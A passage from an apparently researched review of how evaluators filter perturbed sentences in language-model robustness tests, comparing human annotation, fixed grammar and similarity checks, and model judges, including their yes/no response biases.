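Morris and colleagues paid six cents per meaning rating and collected ten ratings per sentence. At that price, 10,000 sentences would cost $6,000, so evaluators tend to check samples. For *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models decline to answer when their source text is defective, one expert checked 180 perturbations per benchmark, ten from each of 18 categories. Even if all ten are good, up to 26% of that category could still be bad, at 95% confidence. With only one expert, evaluators also cannot measure disagreement between judges.

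Acceptability comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no verdict requires a cut-off. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, even the original reviews did not get the maximum score for clarity, and participants suspected that a computer had altered 21% of them. Morris and colleagues used a cut-off of 4, which means "agree", but an average of 4 can come from ten people who all agree or from seven who strongly agree and three who object. On average, only about five of their ten raters chose the most common answer.

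The annotations for Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, show how much disagreement depends on the kind of change. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 reworded test items under five sets of instructions, and annotators assessed 4,452 of the results. A rewording passed if it followed the instructions, kept the meaning and sounded natural. Two annotators judged each one, and a third broke ties. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the first two:

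| Kind of rewording | GPT-4o's sentences | DeepSeek's sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Different prepositions | 0.755 | 0.923 |
| Formal style | 0.790 | 0.751 |
| African American English | 0.451 | 0.589 |
| Active to passive, or the reverse | 0.507 | 0.332 |
| Synonyms | 0.225 | 0.161 |

Annotators agreed least about synonym substitution, the most common perturbation in the older robustness studies. A shortage of bad sentences doesn't explain this, since annotators rejected 23% of GPT-4o's synonym rewordings and 38% of DeepSeek's. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural. For instance, one annotator accepted a sentence beginning "An academic conference is being attended by", while the other rejected it as unnatural, although its grammar and meaning are fine. Because the two disagreed so often, a third annotator decided the final verdict on many sentences.

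*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern for perturbed computer code and attributes it to programmers' different preferences about code. Experienced programmers agreed less about naturalness (a kappa of 0.36) than about meaning (0.52).

Agreement on African American English was also low, though not the lowest. None of the three annotators had formal expertise in the dialect, and two were not native English speakers. They worked from a list of the dialect's features, such as leaving out "are" in "They walking too fast". That sentence is grammatical in African American English but not in standard English, so evaluators need to specify the dialect before asking whether a sentence is grammatical.

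The reasons for rejection are more worrying than the kappa. Annotators rejected about a quarter of the dialect rewordings, nearly always for not following the instructions and never for sounding unnatural. About half of the synonym rejections were for sounding unnatural. It seems more likely that the annotators couldn't tell whether the dialect sentences sounded natural than that every sentence did.

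English proficiency also affected how often participants spotted altered texts in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Those with professional proficiency did so 64.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% and 57.0% for the other two groups, one of which was native and bilingual speakers. Proficiency did not affect whether participants chose the original sentiment label, which is another reason to have judges do the task.

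### Better questions and more judges

Some disagreement comes from how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether two sentences are "similar", because people tend to say yes when the sentences share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. They instead asked whether the changes preserved the meaning, and highlighted the characters that differed. For grammar, they recommend showing both versions and asking whether the changes introduced errors.

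Evaluators can also define each criterion and let judges express doubt. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests models as judges of research agents, human annotators saw the intended type of error, its definition and a marked-up comparison of the two texts, then answered "valid", "invalid" or "ambiguous". The third option means annotators don't have to choose arbitrarily between yes and no in borderline cases, though evaluators must still decide whether to keep those cases in the test. For *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), three graduate-level annotators decided by majority vote whether each altered problem kept the core meaning and answer of the original, and whether the tested model had got it wrong. Hiding the model's answer until the annotators have judged the problem would be safer, because a wrong answer may make a sound problem look faulty.

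Several judges are better than one because some of their mistakes cancel out. Wang and colleagues trained their workers on 20 ordinary examples and kept those who got at least 85% right. On a further 100 examples per task, the remaining workers were individually right 80.4% to 89.2% of the time, depending on the task, while their combined vote was right 85.0% to 95.0% of the time.

The number of votes to require depends on which error is worse. Suppose five judges are each right 80.4% of the time, the lowest of those figures, and make their mistakes independently. The probability that at least four judge a valid sentence correctly is 0.804⁵ + 5 × 0.804⁴ × 0.196 = 0.745. A four-vote rule would therefore discard about a quarter of the valid sentences, but four judges would agree on the same wrong answer less than 1% of the time. This rule suits evaluators who want every reported failure to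 be genuine. Requiring only three votes would keep more valid sentences but also more bad ones.

Voting doesn't help when all the judges lack the same knowledge. Ten people who don't speak African American English may agree more reliably than three do and still be wrong about what its speakers would say. The remedy is to recruit speakers of the dialect. For Singlish, for example, Otmakhova and colleagues used only annotators from Singapore.

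## The case for grammar rules, parsers and numerical scores

A fixed procedure, such as a grammar checker or a formula with a cut-off, avoids the expense of human judges and the circularity of a model judging its own sentences. The main argument for it is fairness, since a grammar checker applies the same rules to every model's test. If each model filters its own test, a lenient model and a strict one are tested on different sentences, and nobody can tell how much of the gap between their scores comes from the filtering. Another team can also reproduce the verdicts by running the same version of the program on the same sentences.

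A consistent filter can still be inaccurate. A program that rejected every sentence containing the letter "q" would be just as fair and repeatable. The value of a fixed check depends on how closely what it measures tracks meaning and grammar.

### What each check measures

A grammar checker looks for known types of error, such as a plural verb after a singular subject. Evaluators usually count only the errors that the perturbation added, as Morris and colleagues did for their 38% figure. Grammar checkers miss many errors, though. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, the checker found errors in fewer than half as many altered texts as readers did. They also can't detect nonsense that breaks no grammar rule.

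A parser labels each word with its part of speech and its grammatical link to another word. In "The acting is superb", for example, "acting" is a noun and the subject. Evaluators can require the perturbed sentence to have the same labels as the original. This works when one word is swapped for another of the same kind, but good rewordings often change the sentence's structure and so fail this check.

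Perplexity is high for unexpected text, which isn't necessarily ungrammatical. The linguist Noam Chomsky made this point in 1957 with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a grammatical sentence that was very improbable when he wrote it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, express the relationship as a formula:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

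Here s is the sentence, m is a message it might express, and g is whether the writer expressed that message grammatically. The sum covers every possible message and both values of g. The last factor, P(m), makes even a grammatical sentence improbable if its message is unusual. GPT-2, for instance, assigns a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people mostly write about one moon.

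Hu and colleagues predicted that probability would separate unrelated good and bad sentences poorly, and their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported this. An absolute probability cut-off, like the one in SelfPrompt, will therefore discard some good sentences about rare subjects and keep some bad ones about common subjects.

Probability is more informative within a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, because both express nearly the same message. This is a reason to compare each perturbed sentence with its original, but many perturbations also change the message. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a model may assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" than to "Cordelia went to the store herself", because "Cordelia" is a rare name. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish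 between possible and impossible language* (2025) questions whether differences in probability are a specific sign of grammar at all, since they also reflect knowledge about events.

Some sensitivity to a sentence's message is useful in a filter meant to check sense as well as grammar. It lets perplexity catch "The acting is diagonal", but a sensible but rare statement can get the same score as nonsense.

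Embedding similarity can miss a reversal of meaning, because words with opposite meanings often appear in similar contexts and so have similar embeddings. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, found a cosine similarity of 0.846 between "reject" and "accept" in BERT, and 0.978 between "Tom" and "Jack". In a long sentence, the many unchanged words also hide the effect of the changed one. *NLP Verification* uses the term "embedding gap" for mismatches between embedding distance and meaning. In its example, a user says they like chatting to a human and asks "are you one?". Vicuna reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the user is talking to a person. If the two sentences have similar embeddings, a similarity filter will keep the bad rewording.

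An entailment model estimates the probability that one text follows from another. Evaluators need to run it in both directions, because "The acting is superb and the plot is weak" entails "The acting is superb" but not the reverse. A check in only the first direction could miss the loss of the claim about the plot. Bad grammar also tends to have little effect on entailment scores.

Suppose a program changes "The acting is superb" to "The acting is diagonal", which is grammatical nonsense, or to "Superb is the acting", which is correct but unusual. A good filter would discard the first of these and keep the other. The way each check works suggests these verdicts:

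| Check | "The acting is diagonal" | "Superb is the acting" |
|---|---|---|
| New grammar errors | keep | probably keep |
| Same parse tree | keep | discard |
| Perplexity | probably discard | probably discard |
| Embedding similarity | uncertain | probably keep |
| Two-way entailment | probably discard | probably keep |

Two-way entailment does best on these examples, but mostly because they don't test its weaknesses. It might keep the ungrammatical "The acting are superb" and would probably discard "The music is superb", as would a judge prompted to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. Requiring a sentence to pass all five checks wouldn't help, because the parse-tree check alone would remove "Superb is the acting".

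### How much a strict rule throws away

In *HINTER*, Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) used a parse-tree check in a test for social bias. Their program swaps words related to race, gender or body, such as "British" for "Pakistani", in film reviews and legal documents. It counts a changed answer as evidence of bias, including when two swaps together change the answer but neither does alone.

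The check first splits both versions into sentences and rejects the new text if the number of sentences has changed. It then compares each pair of sentences by their part-of-speech labels and again by their grammatical links. In each comparison, it allows one mismatch for every word of difference in length. Replacing "man" with "disabled man" adds a word, so the check allows one mismatch, but it allows none when a replacement keeps the length the same. One printed example fails because the parser labels "his" as a possessive and "him" as an ordinary pronoun.

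This check discarded about 129 million of 132 million altered texts, or 97.58%. Souani and colleagues then ran samples of the legal texts through Grammarly, a commercial writing checker:

| Texts | Average score | Average score of their originals |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 79.50 | 78.73 |
| Discarded | 73.40 | 78.44 |

So the kept texts were about as grammatical as human writing, and the discarded ones were worse on average. But a drop of five points could mean that a minority of the discarded texts were badly broken or that most had a small fault. It doesn't show that nearly all of them were invalid, and Souani and colleagues had no human participants to check this. If only 2.5% of the discarded texts were valid, the filter lost about 3.2 million valid texts, as many as it kept in total.

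Souani and colleagues also report that the check saved developers from inspecting 7.6 million false positives, about ten times the number of failures that remained. But they count every failure on a discarded text as a false positive, so this figure doesn't measure how often the check was right to discard a text.

The check can also keep a doubtful sentence. In one review of the film *The Aristocats*, the program changed "so funny and cute" to "so funny and manly". The structure is unchanged because "cute" and "manly" are both adjectives. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer when the program combined this swap with another, and the study counts that as hidden bias. The answer may have changed partly because "manly" is an odd compliment for this film.

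Evaluators with 132 million candidates can discard most of them and still have enough to test, but the remaining candidates are not a random sample. Longer texts and texts with two swaps failed the check more often, so the final bias rate is based mainly on the changes after which the grammar is easiest to match.

Limits on the amount of change have a similar effect. The PromptAttack filter in *An LLM Can Fool Itself* (Xu, Kong and colleagues, 2023) rejects edits to letters or words that affect more than 15% of the words, but sets no such limit for edits to whole sentences. Every altered sentence must also reach a minimum BERTScore, a similarity score that matches each word with the most similar word in the other sentence. The score is 2pq/(p + q), where p and q are the average similarities in the two directions. The minimum ranges from about 0.924 to 0.938, depending on the task.

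The 15% limit rules out any one-word change to a sentence of six words or fewer, since one word in six is nearly 17%. "The acting is superb" could therefore not appear in the word-swap part of such a test. In a 20-word sentence, inserting "not" changes only about 5% of the words but can reverse the meaning, so the filter depends on BERTScore to detect the change.

Xu and colleagues set the minimum BERTScore for each task at the average for the adversarial sentences in AdvGLUE. Human judges had helped to select those sentences, yet roughly half of them would presumably fall below that minimum. Xu and colleagues exempt AdvGLUE from the filter because its sentences have already been carefully filtered. The exemption is reasonable, but it also suggests that the minimum would discard many good sentences from other sources.

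If a sentence fails either test, the filter replaces it with the original. The attack success rate covers only items that the tested model originally answered correctly, so a restored sentence normally counts as an unsuccessful attack. Suppose the filter rejects 60 of 100 sentences and the model fails on 20 of the other 40. Deleting the rejected sentences gives a failure rate of 50%, while restoring the originals gives 20%. For GPT-3.5, the average success rate in one version of the test was 59.90% without the filter and 42.54% with it. The drop comes partly from removing bad sentences and probably also from removing good ones.

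### Separate scores for meaning and fluency

With a single score, it can be unclear why a sentence failed, so some filters measure meaning and fluency separately. Before building AEON, Huang and colleagues measured how often existing tests reported false failures. They used four programs to alter text from five datasets and tested BERT-based classifiers on the results. People then judged 500 altered texts that a classifier had apparently gotten wrong. For 44% of them, the human answer differed from the recorded one, which the researchers counted as a false alarm. Only 15% of the altered texts both kept their meaning and read naturally.

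AEON's meaning score compares the original and edited versions using embeddings of the whole text and of small windows around each edit. It gives 70% of the weight to the whole text, 20% to the average window and 10% to the least similar window. The windows keep the unchanged words from masking an edit and supply context. For example, "charged" and "indicted" are close in meaning in a courtroom but not in a question about an iPhone that is "100% charged".

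The program hides each word in turn and uses BERT to calculate the probability of that word in its place. The naturalness score gives 60% of the weight to the lowest probability and 40% to the average, so one very strange word can give a whole sentence a low score.

A text must score at least 0.21 for naturalness. The minimum score for meaning is 0.87 in sentiment analysis, 0.90 in entailment and 0.91 in deciding whether two questions are equivalent. This minimum varies by task because an edit that preserves the label in one task may change it in another.

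In one review, a program changed "powerful" to "terrible". The new version's meaning score of 0.58 was well below the limit for meaning, but its naturalness score of 0.22 was just above the limit for naturalness, so a filter that checked only naturalness would have kept it.

AEON reduced the share of false alarms among the surviving failures from 44% to 26.2%. Average human ratings rose from 2.63 to 3.36 out of 5 for meaning and from 2.92 to 3.31 for naturalness. These results may be somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues appear to have chosen the limits using the same 500 texts.

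A better measure of AEON's accuracy is the probability that a randomly chosen good text scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, where guessing would give 0.5. This was about 0.74 for meaning but only 0.63 for naturalness, so the naturalness score is a weak substitute for a human reader.

*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* instead combines entailment with perplexity. An entailment model calculates the probability that each version of a sentence follows from the other, and the lower of the two probabilities must exceed 0.08. The change in log-perplexity under GPT-2, log(PPL(new) / PPL(original)), must not exceed 0.3, which allows perplexity to rise by up to 35%. Comparing the two versions, rather than applying an absolute cut-off, avoids much of the penalty for unusual topics.

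In one experiment, a program deleted the most influential word from film reviews. 17.57% of the deletions changed the classifier's answer, but only 1.71% both changed the answer and passed the two checks.

The study chose both limits from the observed results. For entailment, it plotted the number of surviving failures against the limit and chose a point on the bend of the curve. It acknowledges that this could bias the results. A limit of 0.08 is also very low, since it can accept a pair to which the entailment model gives a 90% probability of not matching. One of the study's examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This pair has an entailment score of 0.65 and a perplexity change of 0.25, so it would pass both checks, but few readers would consider the new sentence equally positive.

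Crowdworkers assessed a sample of 383 altered texts. The published counts match the study's stated precision only if the columns for false acceptances and false rejections have been swapped. Corrected in that way, they are:

| Check and human standard | Good kept | Good discarded | Bad kept | Bad discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, label preserved | 179 | 66 | 10 | 42 |
| Perplexity change, fluent | 209 | 13 | 66 | 29 |

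The entailment check removed about four-fifths of the texts whose label had changed, but it also removed 27% of the texts whose label was still right. It agreed with people 74.4% of the time, less than the 82.5% a judge would get by accepting everything. It was still useful, because 94.7% of the texts it kept had the right label. The perplexity check let through 66 of the 95 texts that people considered unnatural.

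The two checks together also accepted some kinds of perturbation much more often than others. They accepted 80.6% of the texts in which a language model had removed or softened an important word, and people considered 74.1% of these valid. For texts with a random word inserted, the checks accepted 31.4% and people only 8.6%. A fixed filter applies the same criteria to every tested model, but its error rate can still vary greatly with the kind of perturbation.

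### Fixed checks compared with a model judge

No published study appears to run the same perturbed sentences through both these checks and a yes-or-no model judge, then compare all the verdicts with human ones. Huang and colleagues compared AEON with ten other scores, but not with a model that answers questions about the sentence. In the explanation-guided study, the model that wrote the new texts also reported whether each one met the requirements for meaning and grammar, but the study doesn't use these reports for a direct comparison.

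*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* uses the methods in sequence. A rule confirms that the quantities needed for the answer are intact, a language model checks entailment, and a model judge checks the meaning further. The combination may well be a good filter, but it doesn't show which check would work best alone.

*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to check a program that inserts, deletes or shuffles words in sentences and labels the results ungrammatical. In a sample of 5,000 pairs, the model agreed with that label for 93.72% of the damaged sentences. This is weak evidence about the model's judgment, because a judge that always answered "ungrammatical" would have agreed every time. The disagreements do suggest that some of the program's labels are wrong, as one would be if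 the program deleted "quietly" from "She sat down quietly".

Without a direct test, the comparison has to rest on how the methods work. A model judge should be better at recognising nonsense, because it can use context to tell that "diagonal" can describe a line but not acting. Grammar and parse-tree checks can't do this, and numerical scores do it only indirectly.

A model judge also covers more kinds of text. Parse-tree comparison helps little with free rewordings, and similarity and entailment scores are suitable only when the new sentence is supposed to keep the original's meaning. The explanation-guided study applied GPT-2, which OpenAI trained mostly on English, to software reports that include Chinese and Japanese. A checker for standard English would mark correct African American English as wrong. A model judge can make these mistakes too, but evaluators can at least name the language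 or dialect in the prompt.

Repeatability depends on whether evaluators can preserve the exact version of the tool they used, so fixed checks have a smaller advantage here than one might expect. A company can change an online model without notice, which is why Souani and colleagues limited their GPT-3.5 tests to about a day. But Grammarly is also an online product, and evaluators can keep a copy of an open model and turn off random sampling.

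Simple checks are faster, though not always by much. In the explanation-guided study, making and checking a rule-based edit took about 0.22 seconds, or 37 minutes for 10,000 sentences. But HINTER's parse-tree check was the slowest part of a study in which generating the inputs took 24 days, mainly because there were so many candidates. For a test of ordinary size, running time is unlikely to determine which method to use.

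The strongest argument for fixed checks is that they are independent of the model being tested, but only handwritten rules are fully independent. Perplexity, embeddings and entailment scores come from trained models. AEON's naturalness score uses BERT, and the classifiers tested in that study were also versions of BERT. The filter may therefore remove unusual but valid sentences that BERT models handle poorly, which would make the classifiers look more robust. If the tested model also calculates the perplexity, the filter is still a form of self-judgement, with a number instead of a yes or no.

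Entailment filters have another problem when the test is also about entailment, as in the example of the man sweeping outdoors. The filter and the tested model are then doing the same task, and they may have been trained on the same examples.

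## Whether a yes-or-no question reveals what a model knows about grammar and meaning

A yes-or-no filter treats a model's answer as a report of what the model knows about a sentence. Evaluators can also test that knowledge by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to different sentences, such as checking whether "Every child has studied" gets a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The two methods can give different results for the same model and sentences.

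After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English agreement should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". Evaluators can compare these probabilities directly, or they can give the model the phrase and ask which word should come next. Answering requires the same knowledge of agreement, but the model must also understand the question and apply that knowledge to it. Linguists call this a metalinguistic judgement. Similarly, many people who would never say "the keys is" would struggle to explain what is wrong with it.

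Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the methods on six models, three from Google's Flan-T5 series and three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. Their grammar test used 735 minimal pairs. In the direct method, a model was right if it assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability than its partner. In the question-based method, they asked about each sentence separately, with a prompt such as "Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?", and checked whether "Yes" or "No" was the more probable reply. They also tried two other wordings and a version that showed both sentences and asked which was better.

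The direct method nearly always did best. Questions worked better when the prompt included both sentences, at least for models that scored above chance. Answers also matched the direct measurements less closely as the task and the prompt moved further from plain word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model lacks the grammatical knowledge. In a small test in Chinese, however, GPT-3.5 was right about 80% of the time when the prompt included both sentences, compared with 60% for the direct method.

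The English comparison somewhat favors the direct method, which only has to rank two sentences, over the single-sentence question. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 90% for the good sentence and 60% for the bad one, with the remaining probability on "No". It ranks them correctly but answers "Yes" to both, so it scores no better than a model that always answers "Yes". Part of the gap may therefore come from a bias towards one answer rather than from difficulty in connecting the question to what the model knows. A filter has the harder task because it must judge one sentence at a time.

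### Scoring the answer instead of reading it

Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, made the comparison fairer by ranking the answers too. They asked about each sentence of a pair separately and calculated a score for "Yes":

score(s) = P("Yes" | s) / (P("Yes" | s) + P("No" | s))

If the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Yes", 0.10 to "No" and the rest to other openings such as "The", the sentence in the prompt scores 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80. The model's answer on a pair counts as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher score, even if both scores are above 0.5.

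The researchers tested nine methods on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 English minimal pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model got right with three of these methods. In the template method, they put the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" in front of the sentence and measured the probability of the whole text.

| Model | Sentence probability | Probability with template | Score for "Yes" |
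|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 79.6 | 84.4 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 77.1 | 83.5 | 88.9 |
| Mixtral | 82.5 | 84.0 | 84.1 |
| Mixtral Instruct | 82.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2 | 80.4 | 83.9 | 89.0 |
| Qwen2 Instruct | 79.7 | 80.1 | 86.8 |

The score for "Yes" was more accurate than sentence probability for five of the six models, and two of those five slightly exceeded the 88.6% accuracy of a majority vote of 20 crowd workers. The exception was the basic version of Llama 3, which was not trained to follow instructions. The version with that training scored 15 points higher than the basic one when asked the question but slightly lower when judged by sentence probability, so a question seems to suit the kind of model that people chat with. In Chinese, the score for "Yes" was less accurate than sentence probability for five of six models.

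These results weaken Hu and Levy's conclusion, but they don't justify the plain yes-or-no filter, which uses only the written answer. A better filter could also score the original sentence and reject a perturbed sentence that scores far below it. This requires access to the model's probabilities. Two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probability of any word they chose in one of its models.

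Language models are less accurate when the bad sentence in a pair has the same words as the good one in a different order, which matters for robustness tests that reorder words. On BLiMP pairs of this kind, with bad sentences such as "What did Rose hate reports and James find?", Ide and colleagues found an average accuracy of 71.6%, compared with 87.9% on the other pairs. People's accuracy dropped much less, from 89.7% to 83.1%. A random shuffle usually damages a sentence more obviously than this, so a filter may catch it more easily.

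### The dispute over 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) started the best-known debate about asking models for grammatical judgements with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked the models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 sentences, and reported that the models performed nearly at chance on some tasks, gave unstable answers and were biased towards yes. The models could reply in their own words, which the researchers coded as correct or incorrect, while human participants pressed one of two keys.

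Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested the same sentences and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They paired each sentence with a new one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models assigned the higher probability to the grammatical version in all or nearly all pairs for every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another, as in "The rat the cat chased escaped". People also did badly on those sentences, with 47.1% accuracy.

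The probabilities also predicted which sentences people would accept. The more improbable a sentence was under the model relative to its partner, the fewer people judged it grammatical. The correlation was −0.74 for OpenAI's davinci2 and −0.67 for its successor, davinci3.

Hu and colleagues then gave four models the instructions that the human participants had seen, which were to answer C if a sentence was correct and N if it was not. The bias toward yes disappeared for every model except davinci2. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 matched Dentella and colleagues' labels more often than people did, but davinci2 and davinci3 still performed near chance.

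The davinci results are the most useful part of the exchange for someone building a filter, because a yes-or-no filter relies on a model's answers. The two models' probabilities tracked human judgement closely, yet their answers to a clear question with two permitted replies were almost worthless. Hu and colleagues have good evidence that the models had learned the grammar, but Dentella and colleagues also have good evidence that the models' answers were poor. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 succeeded, which suggests that the poor answers were due to particular models and prompts, not to the method of asking.

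The retest also raises doubts about the answer key. In the study's data, 43% of participants accepted "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which Dentella and colleagues had labelled ungrammatical. Some participants accepted every sentence about pronouns, possibly because they use "themselves" for one person. A model that accepts these sentences gives the same answer as many English speakers, so part of its apparent bias toward yes may reflect a more tolerant standard for English.

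Leivada, Dentella and Günther have objected that comparing paired sentences is a different standard from the one researchers apply to people, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* accepts this point. They are right that the methods measure different things. Each person in their study saw one sentence and had to judge it, as a language model does when it filters test sentences.

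### What newer models do with single sentences

The models in this dispute are several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current ones. Little direct evidence exists for current models because most recent work uses sentence pairs.

The closest figures come from an appendix to *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. Claude Opus 4.6, the Anthropic model that checked the program's damaged sentences, accepted 93.72% of 5,000 ordinary sentences and 6.28% of 5,000 damaged ones. If the program's labels were all correct, the model would have made 314 false rejections and 314 false acceptances, with no bias toward accepting or rejecting. Some of the labels are probably wrong, so the real error rate may well be lower.

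The two percentages add up to exactly 100, which would happen automatically if Claude had been choosing the better sentence of each pair. The appendix describes separate judgements, which could produce the same total by chance, but this is unlikely with 5,000 sentences. If Claude did choose between paired sentences, the result can't show whether it is biased towards yes, because it had to choose one sentence from each pair.

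### A lean towards yes or no

A judge has a response bias if it tends to answer yes, or tends to answer no, regardless of the sentence. People tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for the same habit in five models, using questions about legal texts. The neutral version of a question named two options, such as whether a contract clause was "Valid" or "Void". Another version was a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, this change increased the number of negative verdicts for every model, by between 31% and 203%. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Some of the extra noes were correct, so the shift often improved accuracy.

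The published counts don't support Braun's conclusion that the models were biased towards the word "no", whether it meant agreement or disagreement. A consistent model would say no to exactly one of "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Across the study's 3,394 English items, its noes to the two questions should therefore total 3,394. GPT-4o's total was close, at 3,453. The other four models leaned towards "yes", with totals between 2,374 and 2,712, which means they said yes to both questions far more often than no to both. The models did judge the clauses more negatively when asked a yes-or-no question instead of the neutral one.

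Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, tested more carefully whether models favor the word "no" or negative answers in general. They asked five models to answer as particular people would, either on a numerical scale or by choosing one of two answers. Support for 210 statements about values fell from 74.5% on the scale, counting any rating above the midpoint as support, to 60.7% with yes or no. It also fell when the researchers replaced "yes" and "no" with 1 and 0, so the word "no" can't be the whole explanation.

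They also asked the models about the mood of 213 news headlines. The models called 39.9% of the headlines positive when rating them on a scale, but only 24.6% when the two permitted answers were the letters K and L, which have no negative connotation. The models were also biased toward the word "no". They answered no 76.8% of the time when asked "is this headline positive?" and 59.3% of the time when asked "is this headline negative?". If every headline were either positive or negative, a consistent judge's shares would add up to 100%, but these add up to 136%. Some headlines are neither, however, and answering no to both questions is reasonable for those.

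A model that filters sentences by answering "Is this sentence meaningful and grammatically correct?" may discard good ones because it is biased toward the word "no" or toward unfavourable verdicts. Evaluators could tell these biases apart by also asking whether anything is wrong with the sentence. Answering "no" to that question accepts the sentence, so a model biased toward the word would accept too many sentences, while one biased toward unfavourable verdicts would still reject too many.

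The direction of the bias varies between models. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested 29 models on short inferences, such as whether someone who is probably going to a party might be there. They measured bias as accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes minus accuracy on questions whose correct answer is no, so a model that always answers yes scores +1 and one that always answers no scores −1. In Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, the smallest model scored +0.84, while three of the larger versions scored −0.57, +0.28 and −0.39, in order of size. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model used as a judge has the same bias as other models in its family.

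Half of these questions were negative, such as "Is it false that ...?", and negative questions caused many of the errors. A filter normally uses a positive question, so the results below, for six of the models, cover only positive questions. The last two columns show what a filter with the same error rates would keep from 700 valid and 300 invalid sentences.

| Model | Says yes when yes is right | Says no when no is right | Valid kept | Invalid kept |
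|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 698 | 291 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 696 | 106 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 98.0% | 684 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 624 | 39 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 470 | 34 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 45.0% | 99.3% | 315 | 2 |

A judge like the smallest Qwen would keep 989 of the 1,000 sentences, so it would filter out almost nothing. Using a judge like Gemma 4 E2B would leave very few bad sentences in the set but discard 385 good ones. The discarded sentences are unlikely to be a random sample, so losing them can shift the robustness score in either direction.

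These error rates come from logic questions, and a model biased on logic could easily be balanced on grammar. The researchers also turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the table describes immediate answers, which many filters also rely on because they prompt for a single word. The limited evidence on grammar suggests a bias towards answering "yes". Dentella and colleagues found this bias in 2023. Scheinberg, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Explain-then-Process*, saw it in preliminary tests with single sentences and switched to pairs to avoid it.

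### One question about two properties

The question "Is this sentence meaningful and grammatically correct?" asks two things at once, which survey designers usually advise against. A "no" therefore doesn't show which criterion the sentence failed. If half of a program's sentences get a "no", evaluators can't tell whether to fix the program's word choice or its verb endings. They also can't reuse the answers for a typo test, where they would want to keep sentences that make sense despite bad grammar.

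A yes is also less informative than it looks, because the model may have attended mainly to either meaning or grammar. This seems to have happened when Scheinberg and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose between "Only a popsicle that Danielle admires ever freezes" and "A popsicle that only Danielle admires ever freezes". The second sentence is ungrammatical, because "ever" needs a word like "only" or "never" in the right position before it. Claude first restated both sentences in its own words, noted that both had the same pattern of "only" and "ever", declared both grammatical and picked the second as clearer. The researchers suspect that the restatement hid the fault. Asking explicitly about meaning could make such errors more likely, since working out what a faulty sentence means often involves mentally repairing it.

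Nonsense can interfere with a judgement of grammar in the same way. BLiMP's sentences are automatically generated, and some of the supposedly good ones are very strange, such as "All convertibles weren't there existing". Ide and colleagues suspect that models may mark these down for making no sense even when the prompt asks only about grammar. They suggest telling the model to judge the form and ignore the sense. An evaluator who asks about grammar and meaning separately could include that instruction in the grammar question and tell the model to ignore form in the meaning question.

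Asking separately about meaning and grammar requires extra calls and gives the judge two chances to reject a valid sentence. Suppose the judge is right 95% of the time about each property, with independent errors, and a sentence needs a yes to both questions. A valid sentence then passes with a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90, so the filter discards about one in ten. A sentence with only a grammatical fault passes with a probability of 0.05 × 0.95, or just under 5%. A single combined question could do better if it were accurate enough, but there appears to be no published test of the two designs on the same sentences. Separate answers let evaluators see which question causes valid sentences to be rejected and relax only that one.

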